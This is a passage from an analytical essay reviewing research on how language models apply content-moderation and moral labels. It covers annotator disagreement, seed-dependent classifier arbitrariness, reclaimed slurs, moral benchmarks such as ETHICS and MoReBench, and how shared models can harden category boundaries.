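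Berlin and Swanda answer that people still decide what each category means and where its boundary should go, while models apply the definition and help find its gaps. This is a good reply to the worry that the models are making up the rules. Written rules are also easier to challenge than moderators' unspoken habits. However, Berlin and Swanda do not publish their documents, because these describe harmful behaviour in detail, so the people whose conversations they affect cannot challenge them.

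The method is also better at finding unclear rules than bad ones. The first version of the harassment document excluded political criticism of public figures. On HarmBench, that version led to 26 missed cases of harassment, 17 of which were requests to invent defamatory claims about named politicians. All four annotators had labeled 23 of the 26 as harassment. If every model had applied the exclusion in the same way, their agreement would not have revealed the problem. Amendments prompted by disagreements on other conversations reduced the share of missed cases from 65% to 48%.

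In this test, Berlin and Swanda used the annotators' judgment to find fault with the document. For piracy, they did the reverse. Both decisions are defensible, but someone has to make them, and measuring consistency doesn't help with that.

Even a long document leaves some cases open. Berlin and Swanda checked a sample of the remaining disagreements between leading models and found that the models usually cited different provisions of the document, all of them real. Majumdar and colleagues saw a similar pattern with Bluesky's rules when Gemma 4 called a post rude and Qwen 3.5 called it safe. Gemma tended to cite the definition of rudeness, while Qwen tended to cite the exceptions.

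### Whether models apply the criterion they are given

Models might agree because they share a general impression of what is harmful, even if they make little use of the policy. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) tests for this by having models judge the same texts by different criteria. These included offensive wording, the author's harmful intent, and usable instructions for causing harm. The question "how do I kill a person and get away with it?" expresses harmful intent but contains no instructions, so it should be unsafe by the intent criterion and safe by the instructions criterion, but Llama 3.1 70B called it unsafe by both.

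Existing benchmarks had no separate labels for each criterion, so the researchers made them. GPT-4.1 scored every text from 0 to 10 on six features, such as offensive words and procedural detail, and fixed formulas converted the scores into labels. Five people then judged 200 of the texts independently. Their majority judgment matched the formulas' labels 82% of the time for wording, 84% for intent and 98% for instructions.

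The most informative results come from texts that should get one label for intent and the opposite label for instructions, where a model succeeded only if it got both right. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time, and giving the same answer to both questions would always fail. On ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the four models succeeded between 6% and 17% of the time. On three other datasets, they succeeded between 22% and 53% of the time. The same models were 90% to 94% accurate on ToxicChat's original labels, which combine several kinds of harm, so a developer who looked only at those labels would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

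The four models, which included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are no longer the best available. They were also given much shorter instructions than Berlin and Swanda's documents, so longer instructions might help. But the distinction matters in practice, because a platform might want to remove instructions for violence while sending someone who expresses violent thoughts to a human reviewer.

Models also confuse offensive language with hatred. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) examined the tweets that automated systems scored as most hateful. On average, 38% of them used profane or aggressive language without attacking a protected group.

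A model can even apply one criterion differently depending on whom a statement is about. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) filled each of 421 sentence templates with the names of seven groups in turn, such as women, Muslims and disabled people, and gave the sentences to four models in September 2026. All four scored above 0.95 on balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to hateful and non-hateful statements. But Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. The gap was much smaller for GLM-5.3-Flash, and MiniMax M3.1 Flash missed only two of the hateful statements about women.

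Hy4 missed some hateful statements about women, such as "I really can't stand women like you", although it labelled the same sentence as hateful when it was about any other group. Its explanations often described the missed statements as personal dislike of an individual. Adding a definition of hate speech that lists sex as a protected characteristic did not close the gap. Nothing in that definition justifies treating women differently, so the model failed to follow the policy, and its high overall accuracy conceals this failure. Features that have little to do with a policy can also influence models. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) examines one example, the effect of the word "you" on toxicity labels.

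### Equally accurate models that disagree

Some labels depend on choices unrelated to any policy. One is the random seed, a number that sets some of a classifier's starting values and the order of its training examples. Developers have no reason to prefer one seed to another. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) trained the same toxicity classifier 40 times, changing only the seed. They kept the 35 versions that were about as accurate as a publicly available model of the same kind. On 34% of the test texts, at least two of the 35 gave conflicting labels. For 16 versions of a second classifier, the figure was 24%.

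A text counts toward the 34% if even one version dissents, so this figure tends to rise with the number of versions. Two versions picked at random disagreed on 8.3% of texts, which is still a lot of posts on a large platform. The versions disagreed more often on texts that had divided human raters, but they also disagreed on some where the raters had been unanimous.

Conflicting labels were more common for texts attacking some groups than others. With the first classifier, about 35% of texts attacking LGBTQ people received conflicting labels, compared with about 30% of texts attacking women or men. With the second, racist texts received them more than twice as often as texts attacking women or men. How well a platform protects these groups from abuse therefore depends partly on which random seed its developers used.

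Gomez and colleagues compare such a classifier to a judge who decides cases by tossing a coin. A closer comparison is a judge who tossed a coin once for each type of case and has followed the results ever since, because a platform normally uses one version at a time, and that version always gives the same text the same label. Anyone watching this judge would see a consistent rule. To find out which rulings depended on chance, they would need to know what other equally qualified judges would have decided.

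These were small classifiers, and the model that served as the standard for the first set was right only 58% to 68% of the time on three of the four datasets. The more accurate the models, the less often they can disagree. A platform can also avoid this kind of training by giving a general language model a written policy, but it still has to choose a model.

### Reclaimed slurs

Members of a group sometimes use a slur for their own group to express friendship or pride, but the same word from an outsider may be an attack. A policy that bans the word outright would remove friendly conversation along with abuse, so many people would want a policy to depend on how the speaker uses the word.

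Members of a group targeted by a slur can disagree about which uses of it are acceptable. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked 21 people to judge posts containing one of three slurs, aimed at Black people, LGBTQ people or women. Each slur had 100 posts, and all the annotators belonged to the group it targets. They agreed very little. Averaged over all the questions, Krippendorff's α was 0.06 for the slur against Black people, 0.15 for the one against LGBTQ people and 0.21 for the one against women.

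Some of this disagreement arose because the annotators saw only the text of each post. One annotator thought a tweet mentioning lemonade was about Beyoncé, while another thought it was nonsense. Annotators' answers also depended on whether they imagined the author as a member of the group.

However, the researchers also told annotators to suppose that the post's author was a member and asked whether a moderation system should report the post as hate speech. Agreement was still only 0.17 to 0.20, so knowing the author's identity would not have settled the matter. Interviews suggested that people's judgments depended partly on their own history with the word, and more careful labelling would not remove that difference.

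The study was small, and the researchers recruited through networks for people who work in AI, so the figures may not hold for these communities as a whole. They also did not train the annotators. Training might have produced more agreement, but the trainers would have had to decide the disputed question of which uses of the word were acceptable.

Perspective scores a post without information about its author. For posts containing the slur against Black people, its scores differed by an average of 0.42 from the share of annotators who would report the post if its author were Black, and by 0.14 if the author were not. In effect, it scored Black users' posts containing the word as if outsiders had written them.

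*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight newer systems on the same posts, including GPT-4o and several models built for moderation. The annotators' majority vote served as the reference label for whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory. Across all three slurs, κ ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. One system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful, though its developers designed it to screen conversations with chatbots, not social media posts. Chance and Chang conclude that whether a reclaimed slur stays up depends less on a platform's stated policy than on which company's model the platform uses.

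Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the instructions brought some models closer to the majority and moved others further away. Their explanations changed more predictably, with models beginning to repeat words from the definitions whichever label they gave. An explanation that quotes the policy is therefore weak evidence that the model has applied it.

The low κ is partly due to disagreement among the annotators. When annotators barely agree, another panel from the same community might have reached a different majority on many posts, so even a model that interpreted every post correctly might score poorly against the majority vote. This disagreement doesn't account for WildGuard treating all reclaimed uses alike, but it does make modest differences between the other systems hard to interpret.

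Hartmann and colleagues recommend that anyone who builds a successor to Perspective define toxicity together with the affected communities and document where their members disagree. A platform would still have to decide whether to remove each post, so members who had argued against the resulting rule would have posts removed under it.

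## Moral classifications: when a model labels an act as wrong

A platform can decide what its own rules forbid, but no company or committee has the authority to decide which acts are morally wrong. Models still apply moral categories, and they do so for two different tasks. A researcher who studies moral language may want to know what moral ideas a text contains, while someone who tells a chatbot about a quarrel with a friend wants to know who was in the wrong.

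### Describing a text and judging an act

Suppose someone comments online that a sailor should have obeyed her captain. We can ask whether the comment appeals to authority and whether the sailor did anything wrong. People who think she was right to disobey can still agree that the comment appeals to authority.

Researchers who describe texts in this way often use moral foundations theory, which traces moral judgments to concerns about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Each has a written definition, but people still apply some of them differently. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) reports that annotators agreed less about authority, loyalty and purity than about care and fairness. Modelling each annotator's perspective separately improved a classifier's F1 score, which falls when the classifier misses cases or flags cases wrongly, by 19.9% for authority and 6.8% for fairness.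 If the annotators had disagreed about authority only through carelessness, learning their individual habits would not have helped so much.

Models can also make mistakes by reacting to moral words. In *The Moralization Corpus* (2025), many models labelled a passage as moralizing whenever it contained a word such as "duty" or "responsibility", even in a neutral description or a quotation. People can recognize this mistake without settling any moral question.

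### How the wording of a prompt reversed the errors

Older GPT models show how much such labels can depend on the prompt. *GPT is an effective tool for multilingual psychological text analysis* (Rathje, Mirea and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on 16,123 Reddit comments that people had already labelled, with a separate yes-or-no question about each moral foundation. GPT-4's accuracy was at least 0.89 for every foundation, but mainly because most comments did not express the foundation in question and it correctly answered no. Its F1 was only 0.53 for care and 0.19 for purity.

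Pita (2026), in *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?*, reports that GPT-4 found only about 15% of the comments that people had labelled as appeals to authority. In a later study that Pita cites, researchers showed GPT-4 all the moral foundations at once and asked which applied. GPT-4 then applied the authority label far too often, and people had given the same label to only 13% to 19% of the comments it marked. Its results for care stayed stable. Pita concludes that an instrument whose errors reverse when someone rewords the instructions is not measuring what it is meant to measure. Pita proposes splitting a category into parts and having the model check each one.

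The comparison is weaker than it looks because the two studies selected comments differently from the same Reddit collection, so the prompt was not the only thing that changed. Calling care "stable" is also generous, since GPT-4's F1 for it was 0.53 in the first study and between 0.65 and 0.69 in the second. Pita argues that people can code authority well because the best annotator scored 0.67, but that score seems to rest on only four comments. The average annotator scored about 0.2, much the same as GPT-4, so the label may be hard for everyone.

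In *Perils and opportunities in using large language models in psychological research*, Abdurahman, Atari and colleagues (2024) ran a cleaner test on an even older model. They gave ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, the same 2,983 social media posts with and without worked examples in the prompt. Without examples, its odds of calling a post moral were more than 13 times those of the human raters. With examples, it erred the other way, and its odds of calling a post non-moral were nearly twice theirs. Pita adds that it coded authority 96% more often than people did when it had no examples, and 38% less often when it had them.

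These results come from older models, and newer ones do better by some measures. *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) tested models including Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick. On average, the models missed 19.4% of the moral content in the texts, while human annotators missed 52.7%. The models also had more false alarms, 16.1% against 10.1%. But misses were counted against a consensus that a statistical method estimated from the annotators' labels. The annotators may be overlooking moral language, as the study concludes, or the consensus may label too much language as moral. Low average error rates also don't show whether a different prompt would still reverse the errors.

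### How crowd judgments became moral labels

A model needs some standard of wrongness to judge acts, but there is no definition that everyone accepts. Developers have mostly relied on people's opinions. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks et al., 2020) introduced ETHICS, a dataset of short scenarios with moral labels that covers commonsense morality, duties, justice, utilitarianism and virtue. Crowd workers wrote many of the scenarios, other workers labelled them, and the researchers discarded those on which the labellers disagreed.

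Liwei Jiang and colleagues released Delphi in 2021. They trained it on about 1.7 million judgments from existing datasets, including ETHICS. Anyone could type in a situation and receive a short verdict, such as "It's wrong."

Critics objected that this presents common opinion as moral truth. In *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), Zeerak Talat and colleagues argued against Delphi that averaging crowd workers' opinions does not produce an ethical judgment, and that a system that states the average as a verdict invites people to defer to it. Delphi's developers replied that they wanted to model how people judge everyday situations, not to tell anyone what to do, and they added warnings to the public version. Hendrycks and colleagues could offer a different defence, since they had deliberately looked for widely shared judgments and avoided contested dilemmas.

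Both defences fairly describe what the researchers intended, but "It's wrong" doesn't describe anyone's opinion. The developers could have had Delphi answer, "Most of our labellers would call this wrong," which a survey could check. The platform that accused a traveller of harassment for sending too many messages made a similar mistake.

When a moral benchmark discards disputed scenarios, a high score doesn't show how a model handles the cases that divide people. A psychiatric benchmark that leaves out patients whose diagnosis is unclear has the same problem.

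### What would make "wrong" the right label

Philosophers disagree about what makes a moral judgment correct, or whether anything does. Suppose a woman falsely tells her dying father that his estranged son called to ask about him, and a model labels her lie as wrong.

A moral realist thinks that whether a particular lie is wrong doesn't depend on what anyone believes about it, and that a model's label is correct if it matches this fact. Agreement among judges can then be evidence that the label is correct, but the judges could all be mistaken. Large majorities in many societies once accepted slavery, and a model trained on their judgments would have consistently labelled it permissible.

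For a relativist, an act is wrong only by the standards of some group, so a label that doesn't specify the group is incomplete. The woman's church might forbid all lying while her neighbours think it kind to lie to comfort the dying. Agreement within a group is strong evidence of that group's standards but no evidence of any other group's. Even the strong evidence is not conclusive, because people sometimes misapply standards they accept.

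A relativist would want to know whose standards a model's answers reflect. Abdurahman and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a moral questionnaire 1,000 times and compared its answers with those of people from 19 populations. The variance of its answers was 43 to 121 times smaller than the variance of theirs, so the model's answers could not represent the range of people's views.

Expressivists hold that someone who calls a lie wrong is expressing disapproval of it, not describing a moral fact. They can still criticise a judgment that rests on a false belief or clashes with the speaker's other attitudes. Some also speak of moral truth, but they don't mean a separate fact that judges might detect. On this view, agreement shows that the judges share an attitude. If a model has no attitudes to express, its label can at best accurately report other people's attitudes.

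A proceduralist would ask how the judges reached their verdict. On this view, the lie is wrong if people would condemn it after a suitable procedure, such as a discussion in which informed people give everyone's interests a fair hearing. Crowd workers who click through scenarios on their own have not held such a discussion, so their agreement has no special authority, though it might help predict the outcome of one.

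Only the relativist comes close to treating a majority's opinion as settling whether the lie is wrong, and only for that majority's own group. But all four can find fault with some labels. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, cite a study in which incidental emotional context shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even in scenarios with little ambiguity. If a model condemned the woman's lie only when the prompt also mentioned a sad song on the radio, we could tell that something had gone wrong without a theory of morality.

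### When agreement is evidence

Moral realists have the strongest reason to treat agreement as evidence, because the truth might explain it. If ten strangers describe the same car leaving a robbery, they probably saw that car. Their agreement is much weaker evidence if they all read the description in the same newspaper.

Suppose there are moral facts and each of ten judges is right 80% of the time, whether or not the act is wrong. One judge's verdict of "wrong" is then 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 times as likely if the act is wrong as if it isn't. If the judges err independently, ten such verdicts multiply the odds that the act is wrong by 4¹⁰, or about a million. If the judges are exact copies of one another, ten verdicts multiply the odds by 4, the same as a single verdict. If their training would have led them all to condemn the act whether or not it was wrong, the multiplier is 1, so their agreement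 is no evidence that it was wrong.

In practice, nobody can check the figure of 80%, because that would require a set of moral answers that everyone accepts. We also can't assume that people judge independently, since they may share a religion, an upbringing, or perhaps moral instincts that evolved for reasons unrelated to moral truth. A realist can still give more weight to agreement between people from very different traditions, since they have fewer influences in common.

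Agreement among models from different companies offers less support than it might seem to, because the models tend to err together, as Kohli's nine judges did, and their moral judgments are alike too. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, asked ten models from nine providers which of two people was morally better, describing each person by two acts. One person might have run into a burning building to save a stranger but also punched a friend during an argument, while the other had done two small kindnesses.

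In five comparisons of this kind, a group of 25 people disagreed among themselves, and their choices matched the models' overall favourite 62% of the time. In each comparison, all ten models ranked the same person higher. A majority of the people also chose that person each time, so this doesn't show that the models were wrong. But someone who consulted only the models would have seen no sign that people disagree. The models' ratings of all 160 fictional people were also very similar, with an average correlation of 0.94 between pairs of models.

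The same experiment bears on what we can learn from datasets such as ETHICS, which mostly ask about one act at a time. Zhang and colleagues had the models compare single acts and converted the results into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. The sum of the ratings for a person's two acts accounted for 73% of the variation in how the models rated the person. Some of the remaining variation came from a bonus for extreme acts. People with one extreme virtue and one minor wrong scored 35 points higher on average than people with two minor virtues, although the two groups' acts had almost the same total rating.

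On the usual Elo scale, a 35-point lead means winning about 55% of the time, so the bonus is small. However, it appeared in all ten models, and a test of single acts could not have detected it, so a developer who wants to claim that a model judges people well needs evidence from tests in which the model judges people.

### The same verdict for different reasons

Judges who agree that an act is wrong may disagree about why. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) compared people's and models' verdicts and the reasons behind them. They selected 500 ETHICS scenarios, 100 from each of its five parts, and left out those that a reader could answer from factual plausibility or the wording alone. Three people from a pool of five labelled each scenario. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the human majority on 88% to 89% of the scenarios.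 On average, pairs of models agreed on 91% of scenarios and pairs of people on 88%.

For scenarios about everyday conduct, each judge who called an act wrong also chose one or more reasons from a list of ten, such as harm, dishonesty or a broken promise. The researchers measured the overlap between two judges as the number of reasons both chose divided by the number either chose. If one judge picks harm and disrespect while another picks harm and injustice, they share one reason out of three, an overlap of 0.33.

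In other scenarios, the judges decided whether someone had a reasonable excuse for not doing a duty. They classified the excuse as impossible to fulfil, irrelevant, morally right or morally wrong, and could add reasons from the same list. The last column of the table gives the share of pairs that chose the same classification. The middle row includes four smaller open models as well as the three leading ones.

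| Who is compared | Overlap in reasons, everyday conduct | Overlap in reasons, duties | Same classification of the excuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| A person and a model | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| Two leading models | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.77 |

The table gives only modest support to the sharp contrast between people and models that the paper's title suggests. People's reasons overlapped slightly less with the models' reasons than with one another's. By the same measure, two people who agree on a verdict are often not aligned either. The bigger difference is how similar the leading models' reasons were to each other's, which is a further sign that these models are not independent judges.

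Still, the models differed from people in a consistent direction. In one scenario, someone says he doesn't have to pay cash at a toll booth because he stole the car. Everyone rejected the excuse. Two of the three people classified it as irrelevant, while every model classified it as morally wrong. Across all the duty scenarios, people most often chose "irrelevant" (38%), while the leading models most often chose "morally wrong" (57%).

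The two people who chose "irrelevant" seem to have understood the question better, since a thief owes the toll as much as anyone. The difference might matter if the driver had borrowed the car instead. His excuse would be just as irrelevant, but a model whose verdict had depended on the theft might accept it. Machidon and colleagues did not test such variations. They also warn that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its verdict. Their findings therefore concern how models justify their labels, and a model with odd justifications might still give good verdicts in new cases. People's stated reasons can also be rationalisations.

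All five annotators shared a broadly Central European background, which makes some of the disagreements harder to interpret. One scenario concerned a seller who thinks he deserves a customer's recommendation because he sold the customer a nice truck. All three annotators found this reasonable, but the leading models did not. A relativist might attribute the difference to local custom, while a realist would say that either the annotators or the models were mistaken, but couldn't tell which from the labels.

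### Scoring the reasoning instead of the verdict

One response is to grade a model's reasoning instead of its verdicts. MoReBench, a 2025 benchmark, does this with moral dilemmas. Philosophers wrote 10 to 30 criteria for each dilemma, such as whether an answer identifies the people affected, and another model decides which criteria each answer meets. Leading models scored around 60% to 75%, which seemed to show that they reason rather poorly about morality.

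Zhu and Lazar argue that the criteria were partly to blame. The benchmark's instructions required criteria that most good answers would meet, without favouring one line of argument. By their count, 44% of the 11,450 human-written criteria broke this rule. Rewriting them raised the average score of 13 models from 70.9 to 89.3. If the rewriting was sound, many of the lost marks reflected only a failure to make a point in one philosopher's preferred way. Messick called this construct-irrelevant variance. Another example is the marks a student loses on a history exam because of poor reading.

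GPT-5.4 identified and rewrote the faulty criteria, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. Both were among the 13 models being scored. They don't seem to have favoured themselves, because every model gained between 16.8 and 20.8 points. But they may have favoured the kind of answer that models tend to give, which would raise all the scores.

The new scores also barely separate strong models from weak ones. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0, while GPT-5.4 scored 89.9. Small models may reason about written dilemmas nearly as well as large ones, which is roughly how Zhu and Lazar interpret the result, or the new criteria may be so general that almost any competent-sounding answer meets them. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that without a human score for comparison, we can't tell whether even the original scores were better or worse than a person's.

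They also accept that a good written analysis does not show what Julia Haas and colleagues, writing in *Nature* in 2026, call moral competence. A model might produce acceptable moral reasoning without reaching its judgments for the right reasons, and it might do well on tidy dilemmas but fail when it has to notice for itself that a situation raises a moral question. A more immediate check would be to have philosophers write deliberately bad analyses that are fluent but miss the main moral issue, and see whether they score low under the rewritten criteria.

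## How uniform labelling hardens a boundary, and when uniformity is worth having

When one model labels cases everywhere, it may do more than repeat its mistakes. Critics fear that it will also harden the boundary of a category, meaning that a disputed line becomes fixed in practice and people stop questioning it. The argument has five steps:

1. The boundary is partly arbitrary, because its makers could have drawn it elsewhere with equal justification.
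2. One system, or several systems with shared parts, applies it almost everywhere.
3. The disagreement that would have exposed the arbitrariness therefore disappears.
4. Institutions, people and the training data of later models adapt to the labels.
5. So the boundary becomes costly to revise, whether or not it was a good one.

Researchers have shown the first step for some classifiers and have partial evidence for the next two. For AI labels, the last two steps are still mostly conjecture.

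### One post on ten platforms

Suppose ten platforms must each decide whether to remove the same borderline post, and each is as likely to remove it as to keep it. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten remove it is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. If they all use one model that is as likely to remove such a post as to keep it, the chance is 1 in 2.

| | Ten independent decisions | One shared model |
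|---|---|---|
| Average number of removals | 5 | 5 |
| Chance that all ten remove the post | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 2 |
| Chance that all ten keep the post | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 2 |
| Chance that two given platforms disagree | 1 in 2 | 0 |

When the platforms share a model, each is as likely to remove the post as before, and if there is a correct answer, an average of five platforms will still give it. A regulator who checked the platforms one at a time would see no difference. But the author's chance of being able to publish the post somewhere falls from nearly certain to 50%. Independent platforms will almost always split, which is a sign that the post is borderline. Anyone comparing platforms that share a model loses that sign, because all ten return the same verdict and appear to have reached it separately.

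The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman have given the best-known account of what is wrong with this. They argue that an arbitrary criterion becomes unjust when people face it wherever they go. A single arbitrary decision wrongs nobody, in their view. An employer who hires only people who enjoy puns is foolish, but the rejected applicants can go elsewhere. Gomez and colleagues recount that Creel and Hellman adopted the term "algorithmic leviathan" for systems with this much control over people's freedoms and opportunities.

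But independent decisions are worse for some people. If the post contains a woman's home address, she may be in danger as long as even one platform keeps it up. Ten platforms deciding independently will almost never all remove it, while the shared model removes it from all ten half the time. So whether a shared model does more harm depends partly on which mistake is worse, wrongly removing a post or wrongly keeping it.

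Real platforms fall between these extremes. Suppose a shared component settles 40% of borderline posts for all ten platforms, and they decide the rest independently. All ten will then remove a borderline post with a probability of 0.4 × 1/2 + 0.6 × 1/1,024, or about 1 in 5. The correlation between any two platforms' decisions is 0.4, close to the average that Kohli found for the errors of nine language models. Even this moderate correlation makes unanimous removal about 200 times as common as independent decisions would.

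### How arbitrary the boundary is

The best evidence that some boundaries are partly arbitrary is still an experiment by Gomez and colleagues, who changed only a classifier's random seed and got conflicting labels on a third of the texts. They argue that this kind of arbitrariness conflicts with human rights law. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets states restrict expression only where the law provides for it and the restriction is necessary, for example to protect other people's rights, and a random seed cannot justify a restriction on those grounds. The treaty binds states, not companies, so the argument is more about what platforms owe their users than about whether they have broken the law.

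Different developers are at least likely to choose different seeds. In *Systemizing Multiplicity*, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) reviewed 80 papers on models that perform equally well but behave differently, and sorted developers' choices into intentional, conventional and arbitrary. Developers make intentional choices because they understand the effects. They make conventional ones out of habit or convenience, or because they have no alternative, as when everybody trains on the same popular dataset. Most choices are a mixture of these types.

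Choices that developers share by convention, such as a standard dataset, probably do more to harden a category's boundary than random seeds do. If ten developers adopt the same dataset without examining it, their models may agree for a reason unrelated to the category. Using different seeds will make their models disagree on some cases, and somebody may notice.

Only some labelling decisions are arbitrary, though. Gomez and colleagues' classifiers mostly agreed with one another, and many posts are far from the boundary. An arbitrary line can also be legitimate if a proper authority drew it in public for a purpose that needs a line, as with the age of adulthood.

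### How widely one system applies it

Monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same model or on models with shared parts. The word comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a region's harvest if every farmer plants the same crop. The clearest examples are in hiring. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) report that about 700 companies, including over 30% of the Fortune 100, used tools from a single supplier, HireVue.

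Content moderation is harder to assess. Many platforms used Perspective's toxicity score, but each could choose its own cutoff, and their policies also differ. In Berlin and Swanda's tests, changing the definition altered the labels much more than changing the model did. Ten platforms could therefore use one model and still disagree often if they gave it different rules. They would agree more if they all accepted the supplier's default settings, but outsiders can't easily tell how many platforms do.

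Bommasani and colleagues tested whether sharing components makes models fail the same people. They counted the people whom all the models got wrong, then divided this by the number expected if the models' errors were unrelated. For example, if two models are each wrong about 10% of people, unrelated errors would overlap on about 1% of people. If the errors overlap on 3%, the ratio is 3.

One set of experiments used records of 1,000 German loan contracts and US Census Bureau survey data on 3.6 million people. With the census data, separate models predicted whether a person had a job, whether they had health insurance, and their income relative to the poverty line. The experiments compared models that all learned from the same people with models that each learned from different people drawn from the same source. Models that had learned from the same people were generally more likely to fail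 the same individuals, although there were exceptions.

The models' error rates were nearly the same in both conditions, so checking accuracy would not have revealed the difference. Comparing racial groups would also have missed most of the problem, because the failures were concentrated much more on particular individuals than on any group.

Sharing a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks, had less predictable effects. Image classifiers built on the shared model CLIP failed on the same pictures less often than classifiers trained from scratch, the opposite of what Bommasani and colleagues expected. They suggest that the classifiers trained from scratch had all learned the quirks of one small dataset, while CLIP had learned from a much wider range of images. Text classifiers that left the shared model unchanged had the most similar failures. But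 changing all of the model's parameters made the failures no less similar than changing only 0.08% of the parameters.

These results support the idea that shared data can concentrate errors, but they are only indirect evidence about moderation. The models were small, and each predicted something different, whereas ten platforms would apply the same kind of label to the same post.

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) helps explain why the data matter. If a model trained on a fresh sample would get a particular case wrong with probability q, then t models trained on separate samples will all get it wrong with probability qᵗ, which shrinks quickly as t grows. Retraining on the same sample with new random seeds can help if the error depends on the seed, but not much if it comes from a gap in the sample.

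Suppose posts in some dialect make up one in 1,000 of all posts, and developers train on a random sample of 1,000. There is a 37% chance that the sample contains none of them, so that every model trained on it has no examples of the dialect to learn from. If ten models are each trained on a separate sample, the chance that all ten lack examples falls to about 1 in 22,000. A single model trained on all ten samples combined has exactly the same chance of lacking them. More data reduces this kind of failure, and a shared model can use that data as well as separate models can.

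More data will not settle a dispute about the category itself. If people disagree about whether a harsh joke in that dialect is toxic, a model trained on ten thousand examples labelled under one definition will only learn that definition more accurately.

### Where the disagreement goes

If one model makes all the decisions, decision-makers can't disagree because there is only one. Separate models can have nearly the same effect, as in the moral comparisons where ten models unanimously favoured one person while 25 people were divided.

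But people also disagree in other ways, such as by appealing, complaining to journalists or moving to another platform. Astronomers still argue about the official definition of a planet after 20 years, partly because it is short and public, so critics know exactly what to attack. A single written rule may even attract more criticism than the unwritten habits of thousands of moderators.

A classifier's boundary is much harder to criticize because nobody has written it down. If one platform removes an author's post but nine others keep it, the author can cite those nine as evidence against the removal. If all ten remove it, the author may conclude that the post was unacceptable, or may suspect that the platforms share a fault but be unable to show it. The experiments on shared components don't address how often people react in either way.

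### How people and institutions adapt

In *Kinds of People*, the philosopher Ian Hacking (2006) describes a looping effect in which a classification changes the people it describes, and experts then revise the classification to fit them.

Hacking's simplest example is multiple personality. Around 1970, a few psychiatrists began to diagnose it after some sensational cases. More unhappy people then developed the symptoms their doctors expected. At first a patient had two or three personalities, but within a decade the average was 17. Therapists encouraged patients to reveal more, and the larger number became part of the standard picture of the disorder. In 1986, Hacking wrote that people with multiple personalities could never have their own bars, as gay people did, but he visited such a bar in 1991.

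Hacking doesn't think a name can do all this by itself. He also points to clinics, conferences and television talk shows, to the supposed facts that experts taught and the public absorbed, and to the experts themselves. A moderation label usually lacks most of these. Someone whose posts a classifier scores as toxic may never learn the score, let alone come to think of themselves as toxic. Psychiatric labels from chatbots are closer to Hacking's cases, since users see them and can find communities built around the same diagnosis.

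The looping effect supports the claim that people adapt to classifications, but it doesn't show that boundaries harden. Hacking calls the people being classified "moving targets". *Making Up People*, his essay in the London Review of Books, describes how autism went from a rare and narrowly defined childhood disorder to a broad spectrum. An early count in London found 4.5 cases per 10,000 children, and a US survey in 2006 found 57. Experts disagreed about how much of the increase was real rather than the result of wider definitions and greater awareness. Either way, the category became more firmly established while its boundary moved a long way.

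People can also resist a label. Hacking's best-known case is homosexuality, which doctors had treated as an illness until gay people took back control of how others classified them. People respond to automated labels too, often by evading them. Many social media users write "unalive" instead of "kill" because they believe that filters penalize the ordinary word. If a filter ignores the new word, its boundary stays the same but its label becomes less valid, because it catches fewer of the posts it was meant to catch.

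Institutions can fix a category more firmly than the people in it do. In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star studied how classifications become infrastructure. Once forms, databases and budgets depend on a category, people use it without noticing it, and changing it means changing them too. In apartheid South Africa, one of their cases, a person's recorded race determined where they could live and whom they could marry. These consequences were rigid even though officials used vague and conflicting criteria and sometimes put members of one family in different races.

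Diagnoses in the DSM became fixed in a similar way. Insurers, journals and regulators built their rules around major depression even though two clinicians often disagreed about who had it. A boundary can therefore harden without uniform labelling. In both cases, the boundary hardened because many other decisions depended on the label. AI could add to this by making labels so easy to produce that organisations base more decisions on them, but this is only a prediction.

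A model's labels could also shape later training data. Developers use toxicity scores to filter training text for new models, and researchers increasingly use one model's labels to train or test another. If a filter removes most posts containing a reclaimed slur, the next model will be trained on few examples of its friendly use. If an older model's labels serve as the reference, a newer model that draws the boundary in a better place will score lower for it. Both effects are plausible, but developers can interrupt them by collecting new labels or writing a new definition, and there is little direct evidence that either has yet fixed a particular boundary.

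### What it costs to move a boundary

The software itself is often easy to change. Jigsaw sometimes retrained Perspective without announcing it, and OpenAI promised that platforms could implement a new policy within hours. By this measure, automated boundaries are less rigid than those human moderators learn over months of training.

Labels are hard to change when other things depend on them, such as research that compares Perspective's scores across years. A company that has promised advertisers a certain level of "toxic" content may not want to redefine the word. Medical categories can be much harder to change, as the effort to get the cognitive problems of schizophrenia accepted as a target for new drugs showed. Moderation labels don't yet seem to carry obligations on that scale.

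### The case for uniform rules

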